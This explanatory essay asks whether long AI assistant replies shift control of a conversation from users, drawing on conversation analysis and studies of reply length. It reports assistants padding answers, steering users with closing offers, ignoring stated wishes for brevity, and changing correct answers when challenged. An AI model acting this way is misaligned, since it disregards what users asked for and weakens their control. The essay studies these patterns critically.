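# How long answers from AI assistants affect who controls a conversation

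## Turns, repair, the floor and preference training: the basic ideas

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer people in written conversation. They often answer at length and end by proposing what to do next. Research on how people talk to each other and on how developers train these programs can help determine whether such long replies shift control of a conversation from the user to the assistant.

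For example, a user asks an assistant, "How long do I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" The assistant replies that six minutes is about right for an egg straight from the fridge. It then adds another two hundred words about egg size, altitude, ice baths and peeling, and ends by offering to make a chart of boiling times for every kind of yolk. The user types, "yes please".

Who controlled this conversation? The user chose the subject, got an answer and could have ignored the offer. The assistant produced nearly all the words, raised four matters that the user had not, and proposed the next step. The user's second message, "yes please", makes sense only as a reply to that proposal. But the user may have been glad of the chart, in which case the offer saved some typing. Control depends on how each message affected the next, so a word count can't settle the question. Conversation analysis has a vocabulary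 for describing these effects.

### Conversation analysis

Conversation analysis is the close study of recorded talk. Researchers record ordinary conversations, such as phone calls and family dinners, transcribe them down to the overlaps and tenths of a second of silence, and then analyze them turn by turn. The sociologist Harvey Sacks began the field with lectures at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1964, and developed it with Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson. According to Heritage, in *Conversation Analysis*, researchers had published fewer than twenty papers in the field when Sacks died in 1975. By 2020 the yearly number of papers had increased about fortyfold.

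Sacks insisted on recordings because he distrusted invented examples, which can contain only what an audience will accept as reasonable. A recording contains details nobody would think to make up, and other researchers can check claims against it.

The method treats talk as a way of doing things. If someone says that a vandal has just damaged their car, the remark might be a complaint, a request for help or an excuse for being late. The listener has to decide which before replying, and the reply shows what they decided. Heritage describes a health visitor who watches a baby chewing on something and remarks that he is enjoying it. The father agrees. The mother answers that the baby is not hungry, because he has just had his bottle. She evidently heard a criticism where the father heard small talk, and the analyst can see this from the replies without guessing at anyone's thoughts.

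The same procedure partly works on the egg conversation. "Yes please" shows that the user took the last line of the reply as an offer and accepted it. It does not show whether the user wanted a chart beforehand or would have preferred to ask something else. Conversation analysts base their claims on what people display to one another, so claims about what users want or feel need other evidence, such as a survey or an experiment.

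### Turns and pairs

A turn is one party's stretch of talk or text, from taking over to handing over. In *Conversational floors in synchronous text-based CMC discourse*, a study of an online chat group for teachers and learners of English, Simpson calls this kind of definition crude but entirely workable for typed chat, where messages cannot overlap. In the egg conversation, the user has two turns and the assistant has one.

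The standard account of how turns work comes from a 1974 paper by Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*. Speakers build turns out of turn units ("turn-constructional units" in the paper), the smallest pieces that can count as complete turns. A unit may be a sentence, a clause, a phrase or a single word. For example, when one woman in the recordings says that some people are not coming, her friend's whole turn is "Who."

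Each turn unit ends at a transition point (the paper's term is "transition-relevance place"), where the turn could be complete and another speaker may start. Listeners can usually tell in advance where one is coming. In one recording, a speaker asks "you been down here before" and adds "haven't you". The other person's "yeah" overlaps the added words, because the question could already have ended at "before". If nobody else starts speaking at a transition point, the current speaker may continue to the next one. The rules for this change considerably in a typed chat.

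This account sets a minimum size for a turn, one unit, but no maximum, so a very long turn breaks no rule. When two parties are talking, they alternate, and Sacks and colleagues point out that only the size of their turns is left to vary. With three or more people, a listener who wants to speak next has to come in early or risk losing the chance to someone else, which tends to keep turns short. A chat between one user and one assistant has no such pressure.

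Turns also tend to have three parts, in this order: a link to the previous turn, the turn's own contribution, and a setup for the next turn. People often fit all three into one sentence, as in "Yeah, so I say that would bum you out then, hunh". The assistant's reply about the egg has the same three parts, with the answer at the start, the offer at the end and about two hundred words in between.

The right length for a turn depends partly on who is listening. Recipient design means shaping what one says, including its length, for the person addressed. A doctor may tell a colleague the dose of a drug in four words but take several minutes to explain it to a patient. Two hundred extra words on boiling eggs might suit someone who has never cooked but annoy someone with the pan already on the stove. The assistant can infer little from the user's question about which of these people is asking.

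An adjacency pair is two turns by different speakers, one right after the other, in which the first calls for a particular kind of second. A question calls for an answer ("What time is it?" "Half past two."), and an offer calls for acceptance or refusal ("Tea?" "No, thanks."). Schegloff and Sacks, in *Opening up Closings* (1973), give the basic rule that once a speaker has produced a recognisable first part, that speaker should stop and the next should supply the matching second. If no second comes, people notice, and they may repeat the question or attribute the silence to rudeness or inattention.

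A speaker can therefore use a first part to steer the conversation. Schegloff and Sacks note that someone who wants another person to talk directly about a matter can induce an answer by asking a question. The egg conversation consists of two such pairs. The user's question called for the answer, and the assistant's closing offer called for the "yes please". A closing offer is a question or proposal at the end of a reply about what the assistant could do next. Each party steered once, but the user raised their own subject, whereas the assistant supplied one for the user to accept or decline.

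### Repair

Conversations often run into problems of speaking, hearing or understanding, and repair is the general name for the practices people use to deal with them. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks chose this word over "correction" in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977) because many repairs involve no mistake. One speaker in their recordings says "the bell r-", breaks off, and starts again with "the doorbell rang", although "bell" was not wrong.

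A repair has three parts. The trouble source is the piece of talk the repair addresses. The initiation signals a problem, and the completion supplies a solution. In one of the 1977 examples, Bea asks Marge whether last night was the first time she had met "Missiz Kelly". After a second of silence, Marge says, "Met whom?" Bea repeats the name, and Marge answers yes. The name is the trouble source, Marge's question is the initiation, and Bea's repetition is the completion.

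Schegloff and colleagues distinguish starting a repair from completing it because different people can do each, as Marge and Bea did here. A repair can also be started but never completed. In one example, Roger asks Ken what he thinks, Ken says "Hm?", and Roger tells him to forget it. Speakers often repair their own talk before their turn ends, while listeners usually wait until the next turn to start a repair. The trouble source may therefore be further back when the turn is long.

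The same parts appear in conversations with AI. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, put mathematical questions, about half of them unanswerable, to five language models, the kind of program behind an AI assistant. They followed each answer with one of three initiations. The first, "Are you sure?", signals a problem without locating it. The second asked whether the model was sure that its stated answer was correct, which identifies the possible trouble source. The third proposed a replacement, as in "Shouldn't it be 36?" Some models rarely changed their answers, while others changed them readily, even when the first answer had been right.

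### The floor

Carol Edelsky's 1981 paper *Who's Got the Floor?*, a study of five university committee meetings, distinguished having the floor from having a turn, which people speak of as the same thing. Simpson quotes her definition of the floor as "the acknowledged what's-going-on within a psychological time/space". What is going on may be a topic, or an activity such as teasing or making a suggestion, and it counts as acknowledged if the people present could say what it was when asked. In everyday terms, the floor is the recognised right to speak and be attended to, and it can outlast a single turn. When a listener asks a short question during a long story, the listener takes a turn but the storyteller keeps the floor, because everyone is still attending to the story.

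Edelsky found two kinds of floor. In one, a single speaker at a time developed the topic. In the other, several people developed it together, often speaking at the same time. Turns were longer in the single-speaker floors, and a few people dominated them. This is early evidence that long turns and control can go together, but it comes from group meetings and cannot show that the long turns produced the control. People who already had authority may simply have talked longer.

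Holding the floor requires cooperation from the other participants. Herring (2010), in *Who's Got the Floor in Computer-Mediated Conversation?*, applied Edelsky's idea to academic mailing lists and rejected the view that posting a message is enough to gain the floor. Readers delete many messages unread or stop halfway, and some messages get no response. Writers can't see nods or hear murmurs, so they can tell that a message held the floor only if someone later responds to what it said or shows some other sign of having paid attention to it.

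By that test, most of the assistant's long turn about eggs did not hold the floor. The user didn't respond to the advice on altitude or peeling, and may have read only the first and last lines. The offer of a chart held the floor because the user's "yes please" made the chart the acknowledged business of the conversation.

### Preference training

A person may talk too long because they are nervous or fond of the subject, while an assistant's habits come largely from training. Developers start with a base model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given the question about the egg, a base model might continue with a second question, as in a list of questions on a cookery site. Developers usually train it next on sample conversations so that it responds as an assistant would.

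Preference training then changes which responses the model tends to give. The model generates two or more replies to a single user message. One might be "Six minutes, then run it under cold water." Another might give the same time and add a paragraph on egg sizes. A judge, who may be a paid worker or another AI model following written instructions, picks the better reply. Developers collect a great many of these judgements.

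Judging every reply by hand would be far too slow for the next stage, so developers use the judgements to train a reward model, a second model that scores a reply to a given message. They train it until it generally scores the replies judges preferred above the ones they rejected. It can then score replies that no judge has seen. The assistant generates new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Developers repeat this many times. They usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates the judges, and optimising hard for its score can produce replies that score well but that people don't like.

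Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model. It trains the assistant directly on the judged pairs, raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, so the judgements still determine what the assistant learns.

If the judges or the reward model have a length bias, meaning they tend to score longer replies higher than equally good shorter ones, training will teach the assistant to write longer replies, even if nobody asks for them at any stage.

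### Two separate claims

The suspicion that training has produced assistants that talk over their users contains two claims. The first is that preference training lengthens an assistant's turns. Evidence on this comes from comparing the same model before and after training, and from comparing the scores that reward models give to long and short versions of a reply. A company's standing instructions to its assistant can also lengthen replies, as can a user's request for detail.

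The other claim is that longer turns reduce the user's control. The social psychologist Robert Bales made an early version of this claim in 1970, when he wrote that the time a member of a small group takes up is "practically a direct index" of the power that member has tried to exercise. Sacks and colleagues quote him but caution that the way turn-taking works can itself distribute turns unevenly. In a group, for instance, the person who spoke just before the current speaker is the most likely to speak next, so a few people can end up with most of the turns without anyone trying to dominate.

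That mechanism needs at least three people, but the caution also applies to a chat with an assistant, for other reasons. A user who asks for a two-thousand-word essay and gets one has lost no control. If the assistant had answered the egg question with "Six minutes. Would you like a chart of times?", the user might well have typed the same "yes please". The offer would have steered the conversation just as much at the end of a nine-word turn. To isolate the effect of length, researchers need conversations in which the replies vary in length but the offers and other content stay the same.

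## How much assistants say, and whether asking for less works

Public chat logs show how much people and AI assistants each write in real conversations. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT's models to anyone who agreed to have their conversations recorded and published. They measured length in tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes text. A token is often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and 100 tokens of English are roughly 75 words.

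Zhao and colleagues also counted tokens in two other collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT:

| Collection | Average user turn (tokens) | Average assistant turn (tokens) | Assistant's share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 296 | 441 | 60% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 70 | 216 | 76% |
| ShareGPT | 94 | 348 | 79% |

The last column follows from the other two and is the assistant's talk share, with tokens in place of words.

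Most users write less than the averages suggest. User turns in WildChat have a standard deviation of about 1,600 tokens, more than five times their average, probably because some people paste in whole documents. In *PromptPrint* (2026), a study of how well software can identify people by the way they write, the median message in a sample from 1,034 WildChat users was 98 characters and the mean was 187. Length also depends on the kind of task. In *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of chats with assistants that can search the web, users' messages average about a tenth of the length of WildChat's because more of them are quick requests for information.

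Newer logs show a wider gap between how much users and assistants write. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people online to spend ten minutes on each of two tasks they chose themselves, while chatting with one of 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Participants didn't know which model they had. Their median message was 13 tokens, or about ten words. The assistants' typical reply was about 561 tokens, or a little over 400 words, which is about forty times as long.

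This doesn't show that assistants became wordier between 2023 and 2026. The two collections differ in their users and tasks as well as their models, and people with ten minutes and an everyday task have little reason to paste in a long report. According to Jin and colleagues, more than 60% of WildChat conversations consist of one user message and one reply, whereas the median conversation in their own collection had eight turns. When a conversation ends after one reply, there is no later user message for the reply's length to affect.

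### How much of a reply is surplus

The logs record how long replies are but not how long they needed to be. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the excess length. Their test, YapBench, has 304 English prompts (messages to a model) that need only a short answer. Sixty are unclear or have no content, such as a row of dots, "help" or the number 42. Another 126 are factual questions with one short answer, such as who wrote *1984*. The remaining 118 are requests for a single line of code or a single command, such as one that counts the lines in a file.

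For each prompt, the researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user. The answer to the question about *1984* is "George Orwell". For an unclear prompt, it is usually a brief question, such as "What do you need help with?" They cut each answer until any further cut would make it wrong or unclear. If they kept disagreeing about the minimum for a prompt, they rewrote the prompt or dropped it.

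They then scored each reply by its extra characters:

extra characters = max(0, length of reply − length of minimal sufficient answer)

For example, the minimal answer to a question about the freezing point of water in Celsius is "0", one character long. A 147-character reply that adds the Fahrenheit figure and a note about impurities and pressure scores 146. A reply shorter than the minimal answer scores zero. For each model, the researchers averaged the median scores from the three groups of prompts, so that each group counts equally.

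One of the factual questions asks for the largest planet in the solar system. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, replied with only the planet's name. Three newer models added accurate information that the question hadn't asked for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Jupiter's diameter in miles and kilometres and compared it with Earth's. Gemini 3 Pro gave a bulleted list of facts about Jupiter's size. DeepSeek V3.2 gave a longer list, including the Great Red Spot, and closed by calling Jupiter the "undisputed king" of the planets.

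The differences between models were large, as this selection from the results shows. The figures are median extra characters.

| Model | Unclear prompts | Factual questions | One-line code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167.2 |
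| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

Of the 76 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged the fewest extra characters and GLM-4.5 the most. Half of the models averaged more than about 270, which is two or three sentences. Models with similar averages could differ a great deal in which prompts they answered with extra text. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast had nearly equal averages, but Claude wrote most of its extra text in reply to unclear prompts and Grok in reply to factual questions.

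The unclear prompts matter most for control of the conversation. A user who types only "42" has not set a topic, and an assistant that asks what they mean lets them choose one. Gemini 3 Flash instead gave a long list covering a comic novel, the element molybdenum, the angle of a rainbow, a baseball player's shirt and the code for an asterisk. This introduced several possible topics before the user had chosen any.

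The list of 76 includes some models twice, with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its working before it replies. Borisov and colleagues excluded this working from the count wherever they could separate it from the reply. Reasoning had no consistent effect on how much a user has to read. It hardly changed the averages of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it halved DeepSeek V3.2's, from 426.2 to 215, and tripled that of Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, from 267.3 to 800.3.

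Newer models were slightly wordier on average. Among the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and extra characters was 0.21. Release date therefore accounts for only about 4% of the variation between models, and the correlation could easily be due to chance. Among OpenAI's models, the number of extra characters rose from 22.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 252.5 for GPT-4 Turbo, then fell to 100.7 for GPT-5 and 86.8 for GPT-5.2. The scores cover models available at the end of 2025, so they don't show whether that decline continued.

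Several features of the test limit what it can show about ordinary use. The researchers sent each prompt on its own, with no earlier conversation and no system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its assistant), so the same model may give shorter or longer replies in a company's app. They also did not check whether replies were correct, because they considered the questions too easy to need it. A model that answered only "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia would therefore have received the best possible score, zero. Finally, the researchers, rather than a sample of users, decided what counted as a sufficient answer, and some people who ask which planet is largest may also want to know its size.

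### Requests that need long answers

Borisov and colleagues chose prompts that suit short answers, but most requests to assistants are different. When Zhao and colleagues classified a sample of WildChat conversations by their opening request, 62% were for creative writing or help with writing, and another 14% were for analysis or for an explanation of a decision. Factual questions made up 6%. Someone who asks for a short story or a cover letter wants several hundred words, so the assistant's talk share will be high. Borisov and colleagues accept this point and plan to add prompts for which detail is useful, such as requests for step-by-step instructions, so that the test doesn't reward models for answering too briefly.

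Even for simple requests, the best length can depend on the situation. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments that varied the length of replies. In one, by Haas and colleagues, people using a voice assistant found shorter replies at least as efficient and about as helpful for most requests, but bare confirmations seemed the least helpful for setting timers and reminders. Personality did not predict the length people preferred. In another, by Yu and colleagues, a wordier restaurant recommendation made people more comfortable with their decision when they imagined dining with friends, but not when they imagined dining alone. In the terms of conversation analysis, recipient design has to account for the occasion as well as the person.

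A long reply can also disappoint for reasons other than its length. Jin and colleagues asked participants to note privately what they thought of each reply. One person, who was nervous about travelling abroad for a conference, asked how to prepare and received a standard checklist. This person privately noted that the reply was generic and ignored the conference, but in the next message only asked the assistant for a structured breakdown. A checklist half as long would not have helped this user. The example also shows why a lack of complaints in a chat log is poor evidence that users like the replies.

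Forcing replies to be short can also do harm. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised a small model for long replies during training. Its replies became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

### Asking for a shorter answer

If the right length varies so much, the obvious solution is for users to say how long an answer they want. Borisov and colleagues measured what models do when nobody mentions length. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) tested what they do when explicitly asked to be brief.

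Researchers gave 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three words long, and told them to answer as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could. Many of the questions were about an accompanying long text, such as a research paper or a novel. The researchers counted any answer of more than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o was verbose on 29% of questions on average, ranging from 15% to 50% across question sets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was verbose on 26%, and Llama 3 70B, the most concise model, on 14%.

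Zhang and colleagues call this behaviour verbosity compensation and compare it to the way people hesitate when they are unsure. They sorted the verbose answers into types. Some were vague, such as "It is very large" in reply to a question about the size of a dataset, where the correct answer was 3,029. Others listed several possibilities, such as "Pig, donkey, rabbit" in reply to a question about which costumes some teenagers had to wear, where the correct answer was bunny costumes. Others repeated the question, or added details or unnecessary formatting.

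These answers are only a few words long, which most people would call brief. The models generally kept their answers short, as instructed, but exceeded a very strict limit. The experiment therefore doesn't show that users who ask for a short answer get a long one.

Its more useful finding is that extra words can indicate a wrong or uncertain answer. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer by how many of the words in the correct answer it contained. Verbose answers scored about 12 percentage points lower than concise ones on average, even though this method favours longer answers, which have more chances to include the right words. The models were also less certain when they wrote more. A language model chooses each token from candidates with different probabilities. One candidate tended to stand out at the start of confident answers, while the probabilities were spread more evenly when the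 model was uncertain. It then tended to begin with something safe, such as a word from the question, which couldn't stand alone as an answer, so it had to keep going.

The link between extra words and errors may exist because harder questions produce more of both, since the verbose and concise answers were mostly to different questions. If so, asking for fewer words would hide a sign of doubt without improving the answer.

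In a smaller experiment, the researchers asked two models to reason step by step and keep each step under ten tokens. Judging by the reported scores, Gemma 2 9B broke this limit on about 21% of questions in one set and 44% in another, and GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 51% and 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo was later the least wordy model on YapBench, so a model that is brief by default does not necessarily keep to a limit when given one. But few users count tokens, and both models are now old.

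### Remembering that a user wants less

A user can repeat "keep it short" in every message, but this takes effort and is easy to forget. Many assistants now have a memory feature that stores information from past conversations and supplies it to the model later. In principle, a user could complain about long replies once and never have to again.

Li and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called MemPABench. A language model played four users, each based on a character from an American television comedy but disguised so that the assistant could not recognise the source. Every user had preferences about the assistant's behaviour, including how formal it should be, when it should ask permission and how long its replies should be. A user who wanted "terse" replies expected the answer or next action in the first sentence, at most one supporting point and no closing summary. A user who wanted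 "detailed" replies expected at least two kinds of supporting material, such as background and a caveat. The same user could have different preferences at work and at home.

Over 99 sessions covering four months of simulated life, the users showed their preferences by reacting to what the assistant did, for instance by complaining about a long reply, and never stated them as settings. The researchers then set new tasks in which the assistant had to choose a setting before it replied, and checked whether it chose the one the user wanted.

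Without any memory, the models mostly chose to write more. GPT-5.6 Sol chose "detailed" in all 24 trials, HY4-Preview in 23, Qwen3.8-27B in 17 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 15. A user who prefers short replies therefore starts at a disadvantage with all four models.

Across all the preferences, including those unrelated to length, models without memory chose correctly 49.6% of the time, against 45.2% for random guessing. Three memory systems that search a store of past conversations did no better. These systems look for stored material that resembles the user's latest message. If the user asks about buying a desk lamp, they tend to find earlier talk about shopping rather than a complaint about long replies, which shares few words with the new question. The retrieved material contained a relevant preference in only seven of 334 sampled trials.

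A simpler system, which kept one file of notes and gave the model the whole file each time, raised the rate to 59.2%. It also introduced a new error, with the model applying a work preference at home, or the reverse, in about a quarter of the cases where a user wanted different things in the two settings. A user who objected to long replies about office paperwork might then get clipped replies about a family holiday.

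Li and colleagues also removed the need for memory by telling the models directly which setting the user wanted and what it meant. The models then almost always chose the right setting, but their replies did not always match it. A separate model rated each reply's fit with the setting from 1 to 5. When the models had correctly chosen "terse", only 50% of their replies scored 4 or higher, compared with 95% for 25 of the benchmark's 30 settings combined.

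This is the strongest evidence that asking recent models for shorter answers often fails, but the test of length was small, with at most 96 trials divided between users who wanted terse replies and users who wanted detailed ones. A short reply could also fail by putting background before the answer. The researchers did not test requests such as "answer in one sentence", which real people may use and models may follow more easily.

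One exchange from the trials with the notes file shows that a model can accept a preference and still not act on it. A simulated office worker asked what the company required before an equipment purchase over $600. Qwen3.8-27B chose "terse" and planned a compact block of text with at most one supporting note. But it wrote an introduction about when the rules were issued and whom they covered, six numbered steps, and a warning about a common mistake. The user replied, "That is a lot of words for a simple policy."

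## Who decides when a turn ends in a chat

The simulated office worker could complain about the long reply only after the assistant had finished it. In spoken conversation, a listener can act sooner, because a speaker who wants a long turn has to get past a series of points where someone else could start talking.

### The rules for spoken turns

In their 1974 paper, Sacks and colleagues describe the rules that speakers appear to follow. Someone who starts a turn is entitled to a single turn unit. When that unit reaches its transition point, three options apply in order:

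1. If the speaker has selected someone to speak next, for instance by asking them a question, that person has both the right and the obligation to speak.
2. If the speaker has selected nobody, anyone else may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the speaker may continue, but doesn't have to.

If the speaker continues, the same options apply at the next transition point, and at every one after that until someone else takes over.

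In one of the 1974 recordings, someone calls a civil defence headquarters. The caller says that they just wondered about something, that they have come in from Alexandria, that they have just got home, and that the winds were so bad they are getting scared again. The turn could have ended after any of these statements. The person who picks up lets the first few transition points pass, says "Mm hm", and then begins an answer with "No". The caller immediately asks whether they should go to a motel. This question selects the other person as the next speaker, and that person tells the caller to stay where they are.

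The caller got a long turn because the listener kept passing up chances to speak. Under these rules, a speaker can extend a turn over many units only while the listener consents. That consent may be reluctant, since a listener can stay silent out of politeness.

A speaker can talk somewhat longer without the others' consent by building a long sentence. One man in the recordings begins "I still say though that if you take", and nobody can treat his turn as complete until he has explained what happens to people who go hot-rodding in a big fancy car. Once the sentence ends, the options for who speaks next apply again.

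Sacks and colleagues conclude that a turn is "interactively determined", meaning that the speaker and listeners produce its length together. They consider it a mistake to think that the speaker sets the length and the listener merely recognises where the turn ends. The speaker talks in a way that lets others predict the next possible ending. The others can start there, let it pass or influence where the talk goes, and if they start at a proper point, the speaker ought to stop.

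### The same rules in a text chat

In an ordinary text chat, the user writes a message in private and sends it all at once. The message may contain a dozen points where a listener could take over in spoken conversation, but the assistant replies only after the whole message is sent. Sending the message hands over the turn, whatever it says. The assistant replies even to "thanks", which doesn't oblige the other person to speak in a spoken conversation the way a question does.

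An assistant's turn ends when the language model produces a token that marks the end of the reply, or when the reply reaches a limit set by the developer. While the model is writing, the user can change when the turn ends only by pressing the stop button.

In the boiled egg example, the first sentence of the reply answered the question and ended at a transition point. In a kitchen, the other person could have said "great, thanks" there, and the turn would have lasted a few seconds. In the chat, the assistant kept going. It could take the third option, continuing, at each transition point because the user had no way to take the second.

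The first option also works differently in a chat. Suppose the assistant had asked in its second sentence whether the egg was straight from the fridge, and had then kept writing. In spoken conversation, asking would have given the user the turn, but in the chat the user would have had to wait until the end of the message to answer. By then the assistant might have given instructions for both cases.

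The stop button is a crude substitute for interrupting someone by speaking. Pressing it ends the reply but doesn't indicate whether the user was satisfied, bored or confused. Users also often press it too late, because many replies appear faster than people can read them.

Listeners in a spoken conversation also influence a turn without taking it over. An "mm-hm" shows that they are following and are happy for the speaker to continue. A nod might prompt the speaker to skip an explanation, and a frown or a "but" to add one. A chat user can't do any of this while the assistant is writing.

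An assistant doesn't depend on the user to end its turn. In spoken conversation, a speaker who reaches a transition point and finds that nobody is taking over can add a tag question, such as "don't you agree?", to make someone else speak. An assistant's closing offer looks similar, but the user gets the next turn as soon as the reply stops, with or without an offer.

Recent products have slightly changed the rules for both users and assistants. In November 2025, Mousicos reported in *OpenAI Adds New Time Saving Feature to ChatGPT* that users could now interrupt ChatGPT to correct a request. According to TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback*, they do this with an "Update" button, and OpenAI intended the feature mainly for GPT-5 Pro and Deep Research, which take a long time to answer.

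The assistant can now also start a turn when the user hasn't handed one over. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 can start answering while it is still working and then add findings without another message from the user. In late October 2026, OpenAI also began a trial in which its "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, text some users unprompted.

### Formats that fix the turns in advance

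Conversation is one of several ways to organise turns. At the end of their paper, Sacks and colleagues rank formats by how much of the turn order the participants settle beforehand. In conversation, they settle one turn at a time. In a debate, the order of all the turns depends on who is arguing for and who against. A meeting with a chairperson falls in between, because the chair has the right to speak first and after every other speaker, and can use those turns to choose who goes next. Ceremonies may also fix what each person says.

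Turns get longer as formats move from conversation towards debate, and speakers lengthen them differently. In conversation, speakers mostly lengthen a turn by making a single sentence more complex, since finishing the sentence gives others a chance to start. A debater can finish a sentence and add another without losing the turn. Sacks and colleagues regard both patterns as natural products of the turn-taking rules, but they offer no measurements and say they have barely begun to compare formats.

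In a chat, the user and the assistant alternate, and the assistant's long replies contain many complete sentences, like a debater's speech. The assistant is also protected from interruption, as a debater is. Debates fix the length of each turn in advance, but an assistant's reply has no length limit unless the user sets one and the assistant keeps to it.

The fixed turn order in a chat lets both the user and the assistant write at length without being interrupted, yet users typically write far less. The turn order therefore can't fully explain the assistant's long replies. Something else, such as the effort of typing or the assistant's training, must explain the difference.

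### Is a reply more like a letter?

All this assumes that a chat is enough like spoken conversation for the comparison to matter. One could argue that a written reply is closer to a letter, which readers don't expect to be able to interrupt.

The comparison undermines Robert Bales's reason for linking length with power, which was that a speaker uses the time and attention of everyone else in the group, some of whom may want to speak. A 400-word reply on a screen takes very little of the user's time unless they choose to read it. They can skim it, jump to the last line or come back to it later.

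A long reply also doesn't stop users from writing. In *Beyond Turn-taking*, Kim, Chang and Bak (2025) observed people using an ordinary text chatbot and found that they prepared their next message in detail while the chatbot was still replying. A long written reply therefore hardly counts as participatory dominance, which means restricting the other party's chances to speak.

Chat users also have less need to pay attention than people in a spoken conversation. Sacks and colleagues point out that anyone who may want to speak next has to listen closely to find out whether the speaker has selected someone and when the turn will end. A chat user can see where the reply ends without reading it.

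Some researchers go further and deny that exchanges with such systems are conversations at all. Korbut's *How Conversational are "Conversational Agents"?* reports that Porcheron and colleagues, who studied people using Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, consider "conversational interface" a misnomer. In conversation, they argue, an utterance becomes a question partly because the next speaker treats it as one. When Alexa treated an instruction as a question, users didn't accept that they had asked one, and instead saw the response as a faulty output that needed fixing.

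Korbut disagrees, based on 100 phone calls to a city information line in Russia in May 2019. A chatbot answered each call, introduced itself as a "virtual operator" and asked what the caller's question was. It picked out keywords and had a recognisably artificial voice, but callers still treated its actions, including its silences, as meaningful. One woman asked for a phone number, heard nothing, and rephrased her request twice, evidently because she took the silence to mean that the chatbot had not understood. Others changed their speed, volume and intonation to suit the chatbot, which is a form of recipient design. Some callers said only a word or two, as if typing into a search engine.

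The calls count as conversations by Korbut's standard, which requires that at least one party can make sense of everything in the exchange as part of a conversation and shows this in what they do. The other party need not understand anything, as long as it follows the basic procedures of speaking one at a time and changing speakers.

Almost any system that alternates with a person and produces intelligible language would meet this standard, so the definition settles much of the dispute in advance. We also can't conclude from the calls that a long written reply has the same effect as a long spoken turn, because silence on the phone takes up a caller's time in a way that text on a screen doesn't.

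But people can respond to a written reply as they would in conversation, even if they read it like a letter. The user who skimmed the advice on eggs, for example, still answered the offer in its last line. As with letters, users can write whenever they like, but that doesn't show how a reply affects what they write.

Late feedback is still a problem. If an assistant misunderstands a request in its first sentence, it may build the next 400 words on the mistake. Letter writers have always had this problem, which is one reason people often prefer to phone when they have something complicated to sort out.

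### Letting the listener back in

Several researchers have tried to give users some of a listener's influence. Kim and colleagues began by giving seven pairs of people a chat page where each person could see the other's messages as they were being typed. The pairs had ten minutes to choose songs, dinners and films for a group trip. All 14 people began typing before their partners had finished. They answered questions early, typed "yeah" to show they were following, and deleted their half-written messages when both had started at once. Some disliked letting their partners see their unfinished thoughts.

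The researchers then built OverlapBot, a chatbot that allows the same behaviour. It reads the user's message as they type and may interject "yeah" or start answering before they press Enter. If the user types while it is writing, it abandons its reply and begins a new one. Eighteen people each spent ten minutes with OverlapBot and ten with an ordinary chatbot.

OverlapBot's messages were about 25% shorter than the ordinary chatbot's on average, and users' messages were about 31% shorter. Users sent OverlapBot 13 messages per conversation, compared with 7.6 for the ordinary chatbot. When they wanted OverlapBot to stop, they often typed just "stop" or "okay" and then asked about something else. Kim and colleagues interpret such interruptions as attempts to regain control of the conversation.

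An assistant's share of the text is a poor measure of how much it controls a conversation. Users could interrupt OverlapBot at any moment, yet it apparently produced a larger share of the text than the ordinary chatbot did. OverlapBot sent 16.9 messages per conversation, against 7.3 for the ordinary chatbot. Multiplying average message length by the average number of messages gives a rough share of 80% for OverlapBot and 73% for the ordinary chatbot.

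The experiment can't show that the ability to interrupt made the messages shorter. Unlike the ordinary chatbot, OverlapBot had extra training on transcripts of phone calls, which contain many short turns. Kim and colleagues think this training probably explains some of the brevity. OverlapBot could also interrupt the user, and one participant compared it to an annoying friend who interrupts before you have finished. Overlap may be of little use when someone only wants to read an answer, such as the result of a calculation.

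Length matters more when an assistant speaks its replies. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a 400-word reply takes more than two and a half minutes, and the listener can't skim it. A spoken reply therefore takes up the user's time in the way Bales described, and the comparison to a letter doesn't apply.

Voice assistants have to detect when the user has finished speaking, because there is no Enter key. Many wait for a silence, so a user who pauses to think may lose the turn. *Everything Counts* (2025), a study of how people talk with voice agents, describes users' frustration when an assistant started speaking while they were recognisably still mid-turn.

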